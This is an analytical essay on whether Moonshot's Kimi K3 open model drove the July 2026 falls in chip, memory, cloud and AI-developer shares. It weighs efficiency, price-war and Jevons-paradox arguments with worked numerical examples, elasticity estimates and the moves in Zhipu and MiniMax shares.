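The simpler argument is that if Chinese companies can offer competitive AI at a lower price, developers may need fewer expensive processors than the market expected. Investors made this argument about DeepSeek in January 2025, and The Wall Street Journal applied it to K3, according to InternetUA.

Moonshot's own efficiency claim shows how large the effect could be. If a developer gets 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing, it can reach the same result with 40% of the computing. A lab that wanted nothing more than the model it had already planned could then train it with 60% fewer chips. For chip sales to fall in this way, three things have to be true:

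1. Moonshot needed much less computing than American labs do for a model of similar quality. Its 2.5-fold gain is a comparison with its own K2, and American labs may have made similar gains without announcing them. Proof that K3's training run was about as large as those of its American rivals would refute this premise.
2. Other developers can make the same saving. Moonshot has described its methods publicly, so they can try. If they find little benefit, or already use something equivalent, the premise fails.
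3. Developers use the saving to buy fewer chips, when they could train larger models or serve more customers. Orders that kept growing after the new methods had spread would count heavily against this, as they did after DeepSeek. Many analysts expect efficiency to raise total demand.

This argument was weaker in July 2026 than in January 2025, because Moonshot had published no training cost for investors to point to.

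### If cheap rivals cut the labs' revenue

The argument about prices does not require K3 to be efficient. Moonshot could have used as much computing as OpenAI and still done the damage, provided that customers could get similar work done for less money. Steve Hou of Silicon Data made the first step of this argument to Ji and Pedone, saying that open models which catch up in capability will put "pricing pressure on the frontier labs". From there it runs through five premises, numbered on from the list above:

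4. Token prices fall. Any cloud company can offer an open model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. Ameya Karnitkar of the AI measurement company Larridin told Gordon that hosts of open models pay only for "GPUs and energy", while Anthropic also has to recover the cost of its research. Quartz compared the result to oil and airlines, where prices fall until only the cheapest producers survive. The premise is false if OpenAI and Anthropic keep both their prices and their customers for many months after an open model has caught up.

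5. The labs' revenue falls short of their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion of annualised revenue in mid-2026, and OpenAI was projecting a $14 billion loss for the year, according to Hawley (2026), in *Kimi K3's 2.8T Open Model Exposes the Fragile Economics*. A price cut of 30% would remove $30 billion of that revenue if usage stayed the same. Revenue that kept up with the labs' forecasts while prices fell would refute this premise.

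6. The labs cannot meet their cloud contracts. OpenAI alone has committed to about $600 billion of infrastructure spending up to 2030, even after reducing its plans. Cloud companies count such contracts as a backlog of future revenue, which stood at $638 billion for Oracle and $99.4 billion for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI processors, according to Wing's *Kimi*. Unprofitable labs pay part of their bills with investors' money, so a lower valuation hurts them too. Tony Sycamore of the broker IG said that estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined value had dropped by $314 billion. If the labs can still raise money easily, and no large customer delays or renegotiates its contracts, the premise fails.

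7. Cloud companies then cut their capex. They would do so only if they could not rent the unused capacity to someone else, such as a company running K3. Higher capex forecasts and full data centres would refute this premise.

8. The cuts reach processors and HBM. Matt Bryson, who covers semiconductors at the broker Wedbush, told Roytburg that if hyperscalers cut their spending, spot prices for memory (the prices for immediate delivery) would move at once, because the industry is small enough for everyone to find out. Memory prices that held up through a cut in capex would refute the premise. In late July contract prices for ordinary memory were still rising by 20% to 30% for the quarter, so there was no sign of such a cut yet.

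In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson questioned whether prices would fall soon. In a commodity market, he explained, everyone charges the same price, and it settles near the costs of the most expensive supplier that buyers still need. Suppose three suppliers can each make ten units, at $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The cheapest supplier makes a $10 profit on each unit, while the most expensive makes none, so it cannot repay its debts or recover its research costs. But he thought AI did not work like this yet, because customers wanted more of the best models than the labs had the computing to supply. That shortage kept American prices high, and they could stay high until more data centres opened.

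The price argument also depends on how much usage grows when prices fall. Suppose a lab spends 50 cents on generating tokens that it sells for a dollar, and then cuts its price by 30%. It needs 43% more usage to keep its revenue, and two and a half times as much usage to keep its gross profit, because its margin has shrunk from 50 cents to 20. If usage grows by an amount between those two levels, the lab earns less profit but needs more computing than before. Chip orders would fall only if usage grew very little, or if the lab's investors refused to fund the extra computing.

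Oracle is the most exposed company in the chain because it relies on debt. Its capital spending rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, and it planned to spend $90–95 billion the next year. In a regulatory filing in late June, it listed customers failing to pay and data centres left without users as risks to its business. S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk on 16 July, the day Moonshot announced K3, though the timing was probably a coincidence. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are much less exposed because they pay for most of their data centres with cash from their businesses.

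An investor could think a collapse in AI spending unlikely and still have good reason to sell, because share prices reflect risks as well as likely outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the argument's five premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it. All five would then hold only about 17% of the time. If that outcome would halve the value of chipmakers, a 17% chance of it would justify a fall of about 8%. But investors already gave it some chance before K3, so only the increase could explain the selling. For this argument alone to account for the SOX's fall of about 6% on 16 and 17 July, K3 would have had to raise the chance by around 12 percentage points.

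### Late revenue and a larger stake

Chipmakers could suffer even if the revenue were only delayed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made this argument on 9 July, a week before K3, in *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026). Analysts expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, to more than double over the coming years. Slok thought this forecast was too optimistic if token prices kept falling and Chinese models kept gaining users. The revenue would then come later, while "committed capex and heavy depreciation hit on schedule".

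In accounting, depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. A company that buys $100 billion of servers and expects them to last five years records a cost of $20 billion a year, whether or not customers use them. If the customers come two years late, the company has already recorded $40 billion of that cost, and its servers are competing with newer ones. In that case, Slok expected the hyperscalers to borrow more and their shares to fall. Because the largest technology companies make up so much of the American market, he thought the losses would spread to makers of chips and power equipment and might push the economy into recession.

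His evidence that Chinese models were gaining users came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. OpenRouter's data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of paid use. A later Apollo note, *Consensus Just Revised Up Capex for Hyperscalers*, supported his concern about cash but not his explanation for it. Over the month to late July, analysts had raised their forecasts of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, but they had raised their capex forecasts by more, so they expected less free cash flow.

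A price war could make the data centres a poor investment even if the market for AI kept growing quickly. In *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (2026), Thomas Shipp and Tucker Beale of the brokerage LPL modelled the combined cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Analysts' forecasts implied that revenue would grow by about 34% a year, from roughly $280 billion in 2025 to about $1.2 trillion in 2030, and that the businesses would earn 17.1% a year on invested capital. If growth averaged 22%, revenue would still be 2.7 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, but the return would be only 8.7%. In their worst case, revenue grew by 17.8% a year while costs stayed high, and the return fell to 4.7%, less than the cost of capital.

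Chipmakers are even more sensitive, because their sales depend on how much hyperscalers buy each year. If capex stayed at its 2026 level, hyperscalers would keep adding a lot of computing capacity, but their suppliers' sales would stop growing. Even after the late-July falls, chip shares were priced for 28% earnings growth over the following year, according to Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at Wells Fargo.

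Hou warned of a bigger shock than DeepSeek's because the industry had already built so much. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet spent over $300 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 alone, after the DeepSeek shock. The same percentage shortfall in demand would therefore leave many more machines idle than in January 2025, and their owners would try to use those before ordering new ones. Hou also pointed to existing worries about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. If such a customer fails, the supplier loses both the sales and the investment.

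By then the hyperscalers had more customers as well as more machines. Alphabet reported on 22 July that its cloud revenue had grown by 82%, but its shares fell. Roytburg wrote that investors had focused on its higher forecast for capital spending.

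## The case that K3 raises demand for chips and memory

SemiAnalysis responded to these fears on 18 July, two days after Moonshot's announcement. The firm wrote that K3's more efficient attention method might look bad for Nvidia and for makers of memory and networking equipment, "but the opposite is true". It expected more efficient AI to be used more widely and so to need more chips, memory and networking. Financial News, which carried the statement, also quoted Lee Eun-taek of the Korean broker KB Securities, who said Chinese AI would need processors and memory too, both to train models and to serve customers.

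The investment research firm Morningstar kept its valuations of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft unchanged and called the selling of their shares misplaced. In *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment*, Morningstar doubted that K3 matched the best American models, but argued that even a true match would hardly matter to cloud companies, because a business that moved all its AI work to open models would still have to rent machines to run them. This addresses the fear that data centres would stand empty if OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay for them. However, Morningstar did not show that these customers would pay as much as the labs had promised to.

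### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. SemiAnalysis expected the same of AI, citing this effect, known as the Jevons paradox. Whether it occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

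Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task to a fraction *f* of what it was, and competition cuts the price to the same fraction.

1. Customers respond to the lower price, and the number of tasks rises to *f*^(−*e*) times what it was.
2. Each task now takes only *f* times as much computing.
3. Total computing therefore changes by *f*^(−*e*) × *f*, which is *f*^(1−*e*).

If the computing and price per task both fall to a quarter and the elasticity *e* is 1.5, customers run eight times as many tasks. Each takes a quarter of the computing, so total computing doubles. If *e* is 0.5, they run only twice as many tasks and the total halves. If *e* is exactly 1, the total stays the same. Customers' total spending on AI changes by the same factor as total computing, so an elasticity below 1 would reduce both the labs' revenue and the need for chips.

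In a pure price war, though, a lab charges less for a task that takes as much computing as before, so any increase in use requires more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 30% price cut would raise use and computing by about 20% and reduce revenue by about 16%. A price war can therefore hurt chipmakers only by weakening their customers' finances, whereas an efficiency gain can directly reduce demand for chips, but only if elasticity is below 1.

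### How fast costs fall, and how use responds

The price of using AI was already falling fast when K3 arrived. The research group Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Earlier estimates varied widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cited a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold on another.

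The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggested that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals catch up. A cheaper model that came close to the best American ones within months was roughly in line with this trend. An investor who had built the trend into forecasts had little reason to sell because of K3, unless Moonshot had shown that the premium would now end sooner.

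There is no reliable estimate of *e* for the whole AI market. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues made the most careful attempt in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). Several cloud companies often sell the same open model, and the researchers measured how one company's sales of a model responded when it changed its price from day to day. They estimated an elasticity just above 1. But customers can easily move to another seller of an identical model, so part of that response was switching, and use across the whole market probably responds less. They concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run.

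*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace, also found that overall use responded weakly to price, though some very cheap and capable models had attracted so many new uses that total consumption soared. According to BestHub's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The implied elasticity of about 0.06 is probably too low, because it appears to come from comparing different models. The expensive ones tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price.

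The table applies the formula to a range of elasticities. A result of 1 means no change.

| Elasticity | Use, if cost and price fall to a quarter | Total computing, same case | Total computing, if they fall to a thirteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (from BestHub's figure) | 1.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 (near the estimate by Demirer and colleagues) | 4.6 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
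| 1.5 | 8 | 2 | 3.6 |

Soon after K3's release, OpenAI ran a rough experiment by selling two of its models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at large discounts from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other labs, and a customer who switches labs does not necessarily need more computing, so these increases are weaker evidence of very elastic demand than they appear.

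Average daily use of the two models was even higher after the discounts ended, and OpenRouter attributed this mostly to a few very large users. This could mean that businesses build products around a cheap model and then keep using it. But a few large customers are weak evidence for that, and higher use at a higher price suggests that something besides price affected demand.

The longer record is more encouraging for chipmakers. If the computing needed for a given result had fallen 13-fold in a year, customers would have had to request 13 times as much work to keep the same chips busy. The true figure is lower, because cheaper hardware and probably thinner profit margins caused some of the price fall. Even so, companies kept buying more chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand as still exceeding supply in November 2026.

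That record does not prove that *e* is above 1, because models also improved. People now use AI for work that no model could do two years ago, and they would have done so even if prices had stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed, even though the price of a GPT-4-class model had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years. Customers had put much of the saving into better models. It makes little difference to chipmakers whether demand grows because AI gets cheaper or better, as long as AI keeps improving. Morningstar similarly argued that the real danger for the industry would be a halt in progress, which K3 had just made less likely.

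### K3's own need for computing and memory

Moonshot used its efficiency gains to make K3 nearly three times the size of its predecessor, rather than to build the same model with fewer chips. K3 also uses more than twice as many parameters for each token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The Jevons argument predicts Moonshot's choice to build a larger model, but one developer's choice cannot establish how the whole industry will behave.

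K3's design saves far more calculation than memory. It uses only about 4% of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so it needs about a twenty-seventh of the calculation of a model that used them all. But all the parameters still have to be kept in memory, where they take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each.

For this reason 李's *月之暗面引爆AI交易变局，盘点新格局下的赢家与输家* listed memory makers among the winners from K3 and designers of advanced processors among the losers. Stanley Tang, a fund manager at Sumitomo Mitsui DS Asset Management, said in the same article that memory makers were the best placed of all chip companies because there are so few of them. He thought faster adoption of models like K3 would speed the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and would need still more memory. On 16 July, however, the memory maker Micron fell more than twice as far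 as Nvidia, which designs advanced processors.

Tests of the released model showed how quickly it can fill a server's memory. In August, SemiAnalysis (2026) reported in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that K3 did not fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 processors but did fit on one with the newer B300, which has more memory. With the weights loaded, the B300 server had room to store about 3.25 million tokens of earlier conversation. When the firm replayed recorded sessions of AI agents writing software, the server's output rose until it was handling about eight requests at once. Beyond that, it began discarding stored text before it could reuse it and had to process that text again.

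Kimi Delta Attention, the form of linear attention that SemiAnalysis defended in July, reduces the memory needed for long conversations. *The Once and Future Kimi* compares a standard model's growing record of earlier text to a scratchpad in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the model rereads in full for every new token, so longer chats need more memory.

Moonshot replaced the scratchpad with a fixed-size summary in three-quarters of K3's attention layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on another model that uses this method, describes how it works. For each new token, the layer retrieves what the summary holds for that kind of information, compares that with the new information and adds only the difference. Older material gradually fades. The other quarter still keep a full scratchpad, so K3's scratchpad grows at roughly a quarter of the rate it would if every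 layer kept one.

In practice the saving is smaller. An agent often sends the same long text again with a little added, and providers store their earlier work to avoid repeating it. Moonshot AI said it could reuse stored work for more than 90% of input in coding. With a full record, a provider can go back to any earlier token and continue from there. It cannot wind back a running summary, so it has to save copies along the way. SemiAnalysis reported that the serving software vLLM saves one every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt. The memory needed therefore still grows with the conversation.

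SemiAnalysis based its case for more chip demand partly on the point that Moonshot's method does not shrink K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, Phoenix reported. This is true, but it matters less for a large service, because all the customers on a cluster can share one copy of the weights, while each conversation needs its own stored text. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would be only about 8% of the memory on a cluster of 64 B300 processors with 288 gigabytes each. Anyone who runs K3 needs at least that much memory, and the burden is greatest for companies that want a private copy. A large provider's need for memory depends mostly on the number and length of the conversations it handles, and Moonshot's method reduces the memory that each long conversation needs.

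Efficient models could greatly reduce the memory each agent needs. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate that the AI memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. If customers switched to the efficient models, the number of agents would have to grow many times over for memory makers to sell as much as before.

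### The pause in subscriptions

Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within 48 hours of K3's launch. The company said requests had far exceeded its estimates and were approaching the limit of its computing cluster, according to the portal Phoenix. Phoenix added that this seemed to support the Jevons argument, since a better model had attracted more users and worsened the computing shortage.

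The pause shows that many people wanted to use K3 and that Moonshot did not have enough computing power to serve them. That counts against the expectation that efficient models would leave processors idle. But Moonshot is a small company with limited access to advanced chips, so it could run short at a level of use that a hyperscaler would handle easily. Other companies could not serve the excess demand either, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

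The pause also doesn't show whether total use of AI went up. Some new subscribers had probably switched from another chatbot, freeing computing at the company they left, and others may have been trying K3 for a few days out of curiosity. The pause is also poor evidence of how demand responds to price, because K3 cost more than Chinese models usually do and customers may have been responding to its quality instead. Better evidence would be a shortage that persisted after other companies began hosting K3, with no matching fall in the use of rival models.

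### How soon the demand would come

Even if cheaper AI eventually raises demand for chips, it may do so too late for investors who own the shares now. Businesses need time to find new uses for a cheaper model, build products around it and sell them, so a price cut tends to raise use more over several years than over several months.

Suppose that the computing needed for each task and its price both fall to a quarter, and that *e* is 0.5 in the first year but reaches 1.5 by the fourth. A cloud company with 100 servers would need only 50 at first, and 200 by the fourth year. The Jevons argument would hold in the fourth year, but the company would have no reason to order any servers in the first. Chip shares priced for rapid growth in next year's earnings could fall sharply in the meantime, and investors who had borrowed to buy them might have to sell before demand rose.

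Customers were already becoming more careful about costs before K3. In June, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) noted that Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that several companies had reported unexpectedly large token bills. An index of token spending had fallen, possibly because users were moving to cheaper models. Citadel Securities still thought lower prices could increase use enough to support demand for AI infrastructure. Cost-conscious customers may well use more AI when it gets cheaper, but they may first move their existing work to a model that needs less computing.

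The shortage of computing in 2026 made an immediate fall in orders less likely. The cloud company in the example has 50 idle servers only if it was already meeting all its customers' demand. If customers were waiting, it could use the spare servers for them and keep ordering more. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* described a 20% reduction in the cost of serving its model, partly thanks to programming work by the model itself. The company still said that meeting demand required "both more compute and more productive compute". OpenAI had good reason to defend its spending plans, but a lab short of chips can use an efficiency gain at once. How long the shortage would protect chipmakers depends on how many customers are waiting, which people outside the labs can't measure well.

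The extra demand might also go to other suppliers. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments whom 李 quoted, expected AI infrastructure to benefit most from K3, especially networking equipment and memory. But Tan was talking mainly about China, where he expected government support for open models to speed up their use. The mainland-listed shares of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, were up more than 5% at one point on 20 July. American export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China, so a Chinese boom in AI use could raise world demand for processors without raising Nvidia's sales much.

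## The case that the losers are companies that sell AI models

Some commentators were less interested in chip demand than in who would profit from AI. They thought K3 was moving profit from model developers to their suppliers and customers, while the industry as a whole kept growing. A commentary on the Chinese site TMTPost, whose title translates as "After Kimi K3, Nvidia isn't the one panicking most", suggested that investors now saw a developer's lead as shorter than they had assumed. Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, thought the economics favoured companies that own infrastructure over those that mainly sell models, such as Anthropic.

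Suppose a software company pays a lab $1 for tokens. The lab pays a cloud company 50 cents for the computing and keeps 50 cents for research, staff and profit. The software company then switches to an open model that needs the same amount of computing and that the cloud company offers for 60 cents. The software company saves 40 cents, the lab loses $1 of revenue, and the cloud company earns 10 cents more while its machines are as busy as before.

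### Zhipu and MiniMax

The best evidence for this reading comes from Hong Kong, where the Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax are listed. Investors widely regarded Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, as China's best developer of open models until K3 appeared. On Friday 17 July, the first session after Moonshot's announcement, Zhipu fell 28.49% and MiniMax 15.62%, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). On Monday they fell another 19.56% and 11.83%, The Standard reported. Over the two sessions Zhipu lost about 42% and MiniMax about 26%, while the SOX lost about 6% over 16 and 17 July.

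K3 competes directly with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Zhang Beibei (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, noted that both models accept a million tokens and are meant for long programming tasks. K3 had just taken first place in a ranking of front-end coding on Arena, a site that compares models. Customers could already run GLM-5.2 without paying Zhipu because it was an open model, but K3 cost Zhipu its claim to have the best open model.

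In a note of 18 July, Goldman Sachs attributed the falls to investors' great uncertainty about how competition among Chinese developers would turn out and whether any leader could keep its position. It expected new models from Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax in the second half of the year, some with up to five trillion parameters. Judgements about which developers lead can date quickly. In a report published shortly before K3, Goldman itself had named Zhipu and DeepSeek as the best-placed Chinese developers of text models.

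A doubt of this kind can halve a share price before any customers leave. Zhipu was worth about HK$720 billion ($92 billion) before K3. Suppose investors had thought it had a 40% chance of becoming the lasting leader and being worth $230 billion, and would otherwise be worth nothing. If they cut that chance to 23%, its value would drop to $53 billion, which is roughly what happened.

Zhang called K3 only the trigger, and Zhipu's finances support that. The company raised about HK$4.9 billion when it listed in January and had spent almost 94% of it by the end of June. On 9 July it announced a sale of new shares at HK$1,588 each. The sale raised another HK$31.4 billion, all of which Zhipu expected to spend by the end of 2027. A week after the sale closed, investors who bought those shares had lost about 44%. On 17 July a rumour spread that Zhipu's annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion,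 four times the March figure for its programming interface. Even if the rumour was true, investors had been paying about 92 times revenue.

Zhipu's shares were also volatile before K3. They rose as much as 40% in one day in June, when the company's market value reached HK$1 trillion, but by 16 July it had already lost more than a quarter of that value. The shares were down 9% in early trading on 10 July, the day after Zhipu announced the share sale, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走低 智谱跌近9%* (2026). The same newspaper reported another early fall of 9% on 14 July. But a fall of 28% in one session was extreme even for Zhipu, and K3 is the obvious explanation for most of it.

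Goldman's later forecasts are harder to reconcile with the idea that model developers had lost out. On 3 August the bank raised its revenue estimates for Zhipu by 35% and for MiniMax by between 22% and 64%. It also raised its forecast for Chinese developers' combined annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from $10 billion to $13 billion, but still expected the sector to lose money until 2030. Zhipu could therefore sell more than analysts had predicted and still disappoint its shareholders if another company led the market by the time the sector became profitable.

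### Alibaba and SMIC

Alibaba's shares rose on Monday 20 July, after it released a preview of Qwen3.8 Max at the weekend. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba described it as second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of Monday's fall in Zhipu's shares may therefore have been a reaction to Alibaba's model rather than Moonshot's.

Alibaba's shares rose, but it is unclear whether investors were responding to its new model, its cloud business (one of China's largest) or its stake in Moonshot. Because Alibaba could gain whichever model customers chose, the rise does not rule out that K3 made all model developers less valuable. The Standard reported that Goldman favoured Alibaba and three other Chinese cloud and data-centre companies (GDS, 21Vianet and Kingsoft Cloud). Among model developers, Goldman preferred MiniMax, which it thought had more to gain than to lose at the new price.

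The chipmaker SMIC fell with its peers elsewhere on Friday 17 July, then rose on Monday 20 July. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade*, originally a Bloomberg article, attributed the rise to hopes that competition between developers would increase spending on infrastructure. 李 also mentioned Alibaba's release and the growing tendency of Chinese developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Investors in Shanghai had already known about K3 for a full trading session when they sold SMIC on Friday. Either they changed their minds over the weekend, or the global fall in chip shares at first outweighed any benefit they saw in K3.

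### The $314 billion estimate

OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in July, but both were preparing to go public. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* argued that their valuations depended on the best AI remaining scarce and lucrative. The broker IG's estimate of what K3 had taken off their combined value rose from $314 billion on 20 July to $392 billion a day later, as Sycamore (2026), in *Kimi K3 shock*, explained:

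| | June peak | 16 July, before K3 | 21 July | Fall before K3 | Fall after K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.22 trillion | $1.789 trillion | $1.557 trillion | 19% | 13% |
| OpenAI | $1.75 trillion | $1.322 trillion | $1.163 trillion | 24% | 12% |

An unlisted company usually gets its valuation from a funding round. If an investor pays $1 billion for 1% of the shares, the company is valued at $100 billion, although nobody has offered to buy the other 99% at that price. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Employees and early investors can also sell shares privately, which gives more frequent but less reliable prices. Augment Pulse's *The Big Story*, a newsletter from a marketplace for such shares, warned that these prices may be based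 on few transactions and that nobody should treat them as fair value.

Sycamore's figures came from a third source, IG's "pre-IPO markets", where clients bet on what a company will be worth at the close of its first day on the stock exchange. Someone who bets on Anthropic at $1.8 trillion gains if it closes that day at $2 trillion and loses if it closes at $1.5 trillion. The clients do not buy Anthropic shares, and Anthropic neither receives nor loses money when the price moves.

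This is a weak measure of K3's effect. Sycamore didn't say how much money was staked, and when a price is scaled up to value a whole company, a few modest bets can appear to erase billions of dollars. IG profits from clients' trading and labels the note a marketing communication. Its prices were also far from the others. In early June they put Anthropic at more than twice its May valuation, while Augment Pulse still questioned whether private sellers would get even that valuation. A first-day price also reflects the enthusiasm investors often have for a new listing.

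The direction of the move is more believable than its size. People betting on the two labs became less optimistic after K3, but both prices had fallen more before K3 than after it. Anthropic's later valuation suggests the damage was temporary. By September, people expected its listing to value it at up to $2 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), and by November Insider Monkey's *Anthropic (ANT) is Rocketing to the Moon* was reporting on its Nasdaq shares. 鲍's *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元* reported that OpenAI was considering a funding round at a $1.2 trillion valuation, close to IG's figure after K3.

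### Who would gain

Moonshot is an exception to the rule that model developers lose. In the week after the launch, Newcomer cited a Bloomberg report that the company was in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. By the end of July it had closed a $3.5 billion round at a $35 billion valuation, according to Stepmark's *July 31st Newsletter*. If the $35 billion includes the new money, investors valued the existing company at $31.5 billion, the same valuation that a Shanghai newspaper had reported on 30 June. Moonshot and its investors had probably agreed that price before K3 launched, so the talks at $50 billion are a better indication of what the model was worth to the company.

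Cloud companies are the most obvious candidates to gain the profit that other developers lose. Chinese labs earn almost nothing when others host their open models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Cloud companies also take less risk than developers, because they can switch to a better model when one comes out. The fund manager Stanley Tang thought some models "could become worthless" and that investors had not fully considered this.

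But that arrangement may not last. Goldman suggested that Moonshot and Zhipu could start charging cloud companies a licence fee while still publishing their weights. In the example above, a fee of 10 cents would take all of the cloud company's extra profit, unless the company raised its price. Developers could charge such fees only while their models were clearly better than the free ones.

Software makers gain because tokens are one of their costs. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets said a cheaper open model lowers the cost of building applications and could speed up their use in programming, customer service and industry. One AI investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic with the hardest 5%. Software makers may have to pass most of the saving on to customers, though, because their competitors can buy the same cheap tokens.

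Memory makers could gain too, because they sell to whoever runs the models. Bloomberg's article counted model developers among the losers, along with designers of advanced processors such as Nvidia and AMD, which might no longer be able to charge as much for scarce chips. But investors did not make this distinction at the time, and they sold shares in the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix when the Seoul market reopened on 20 July.

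### The labs' spending and the fall in cloud shares

It is hard for model developers to lose without hurting chipmakers, because their spending pays for many of the chips. Investors reacted to this link earlier in 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed targets for users and revenue. Oracle fell more than 5%, and Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell 3% to 4%, according to Digital Moneybox's *OpenAI’s Miss, Anthropic’s Moment*. OpenAI had been losing ground to Anthropic and Google, which also need chips, but investors sold chip shares anyway. AI shares fell again in October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than people had believed, according to Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

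The dollar example also leaves out training. Suppose the lab had been spending 30 of its 50 cents on computing to train its next model. Total spending on computing would then fall from 80 cents to 50 cents after the switch, and use would have to grow by 60% to make up the difference.

If American labs cut back, Chinese developers are too small to replace the lost spending on their own. Goldman estimated that they would together spend about $4 billion on training and $7 billion on inference in 2026, whereas OpenAI alone had committed to about $600 billion of infrastructure by 2030. Chipmakers would then need many more customers running open models. Profit could still move as this reading predicts, but the industry would probably shrink for a while first.

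A second difficulty is that investors sold Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft on 17 July, when all three should have risen if K3 was good for companies that host models. One reason may be that Alphabet and Amazon have large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted an analysis by Baolian Wang which found that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia had reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, much of it paper gains on assets that are hard to sell. Stakes in AI developers probably account for a large part of those gains. A cloud company could therefore lose money on its stake, and perhaps lose its biggest customer, well before it earned much from hosting K3.

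Morningstar objected to this selling partly because its analyst Malik Ahmed Khan doubted that American businesses or government agencies would adopt Chinese models to save money. His argument is reassuring for cloud companies, but it weakens the case that they would gain at the labs' expense, because little profit would move from the labs to cloud companies if American customers stayed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

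## Whether K3 caused the fall

People on every side of these arguments mostly assumed that investors had sold because of K3, but TNW called the 17 July sell-off "overdetermined" and K3 one trigger among several. K3 caused a fall only to the extent that share prices would have been higher if Moonshot had announced nothing, and nobody can observe those prices. However, the timing rules out K3 as the cause of some falls, and a standard statistical method gives a rough idea of whether chip shares fell unusually far on the remaining days.

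### Three weeks of bad news

The first big fall came on 23 June, the day after the KOSPI and the SOX both reached records. The KOSPI lost 9.99%, and Samsung and SK Hynix lost over 12% each. Foreign investors sold a net 5.79 trillion won of shares, according to *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (Jun, 2026). Technology shares had fallen in New York overnight, and investors were worrying again about higher American interest rates. But Han Ji-young of the broker Kiwoom Securities pointed out that oil, the dollar and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had barely moved. She thought investors were mainly taking profits in chip shares.

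On 1 July the SOX fell 6.3%, and Micron and SanDisk each fell 10.6%. Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* suggested that one contributor might have been a report that Meta was planning a cloud business to sell spare data-centre capacity. A company with spare capacity may order fewer chips. The article also suggested that the fall might simply be the kind of drop common in shares that have risen fast.

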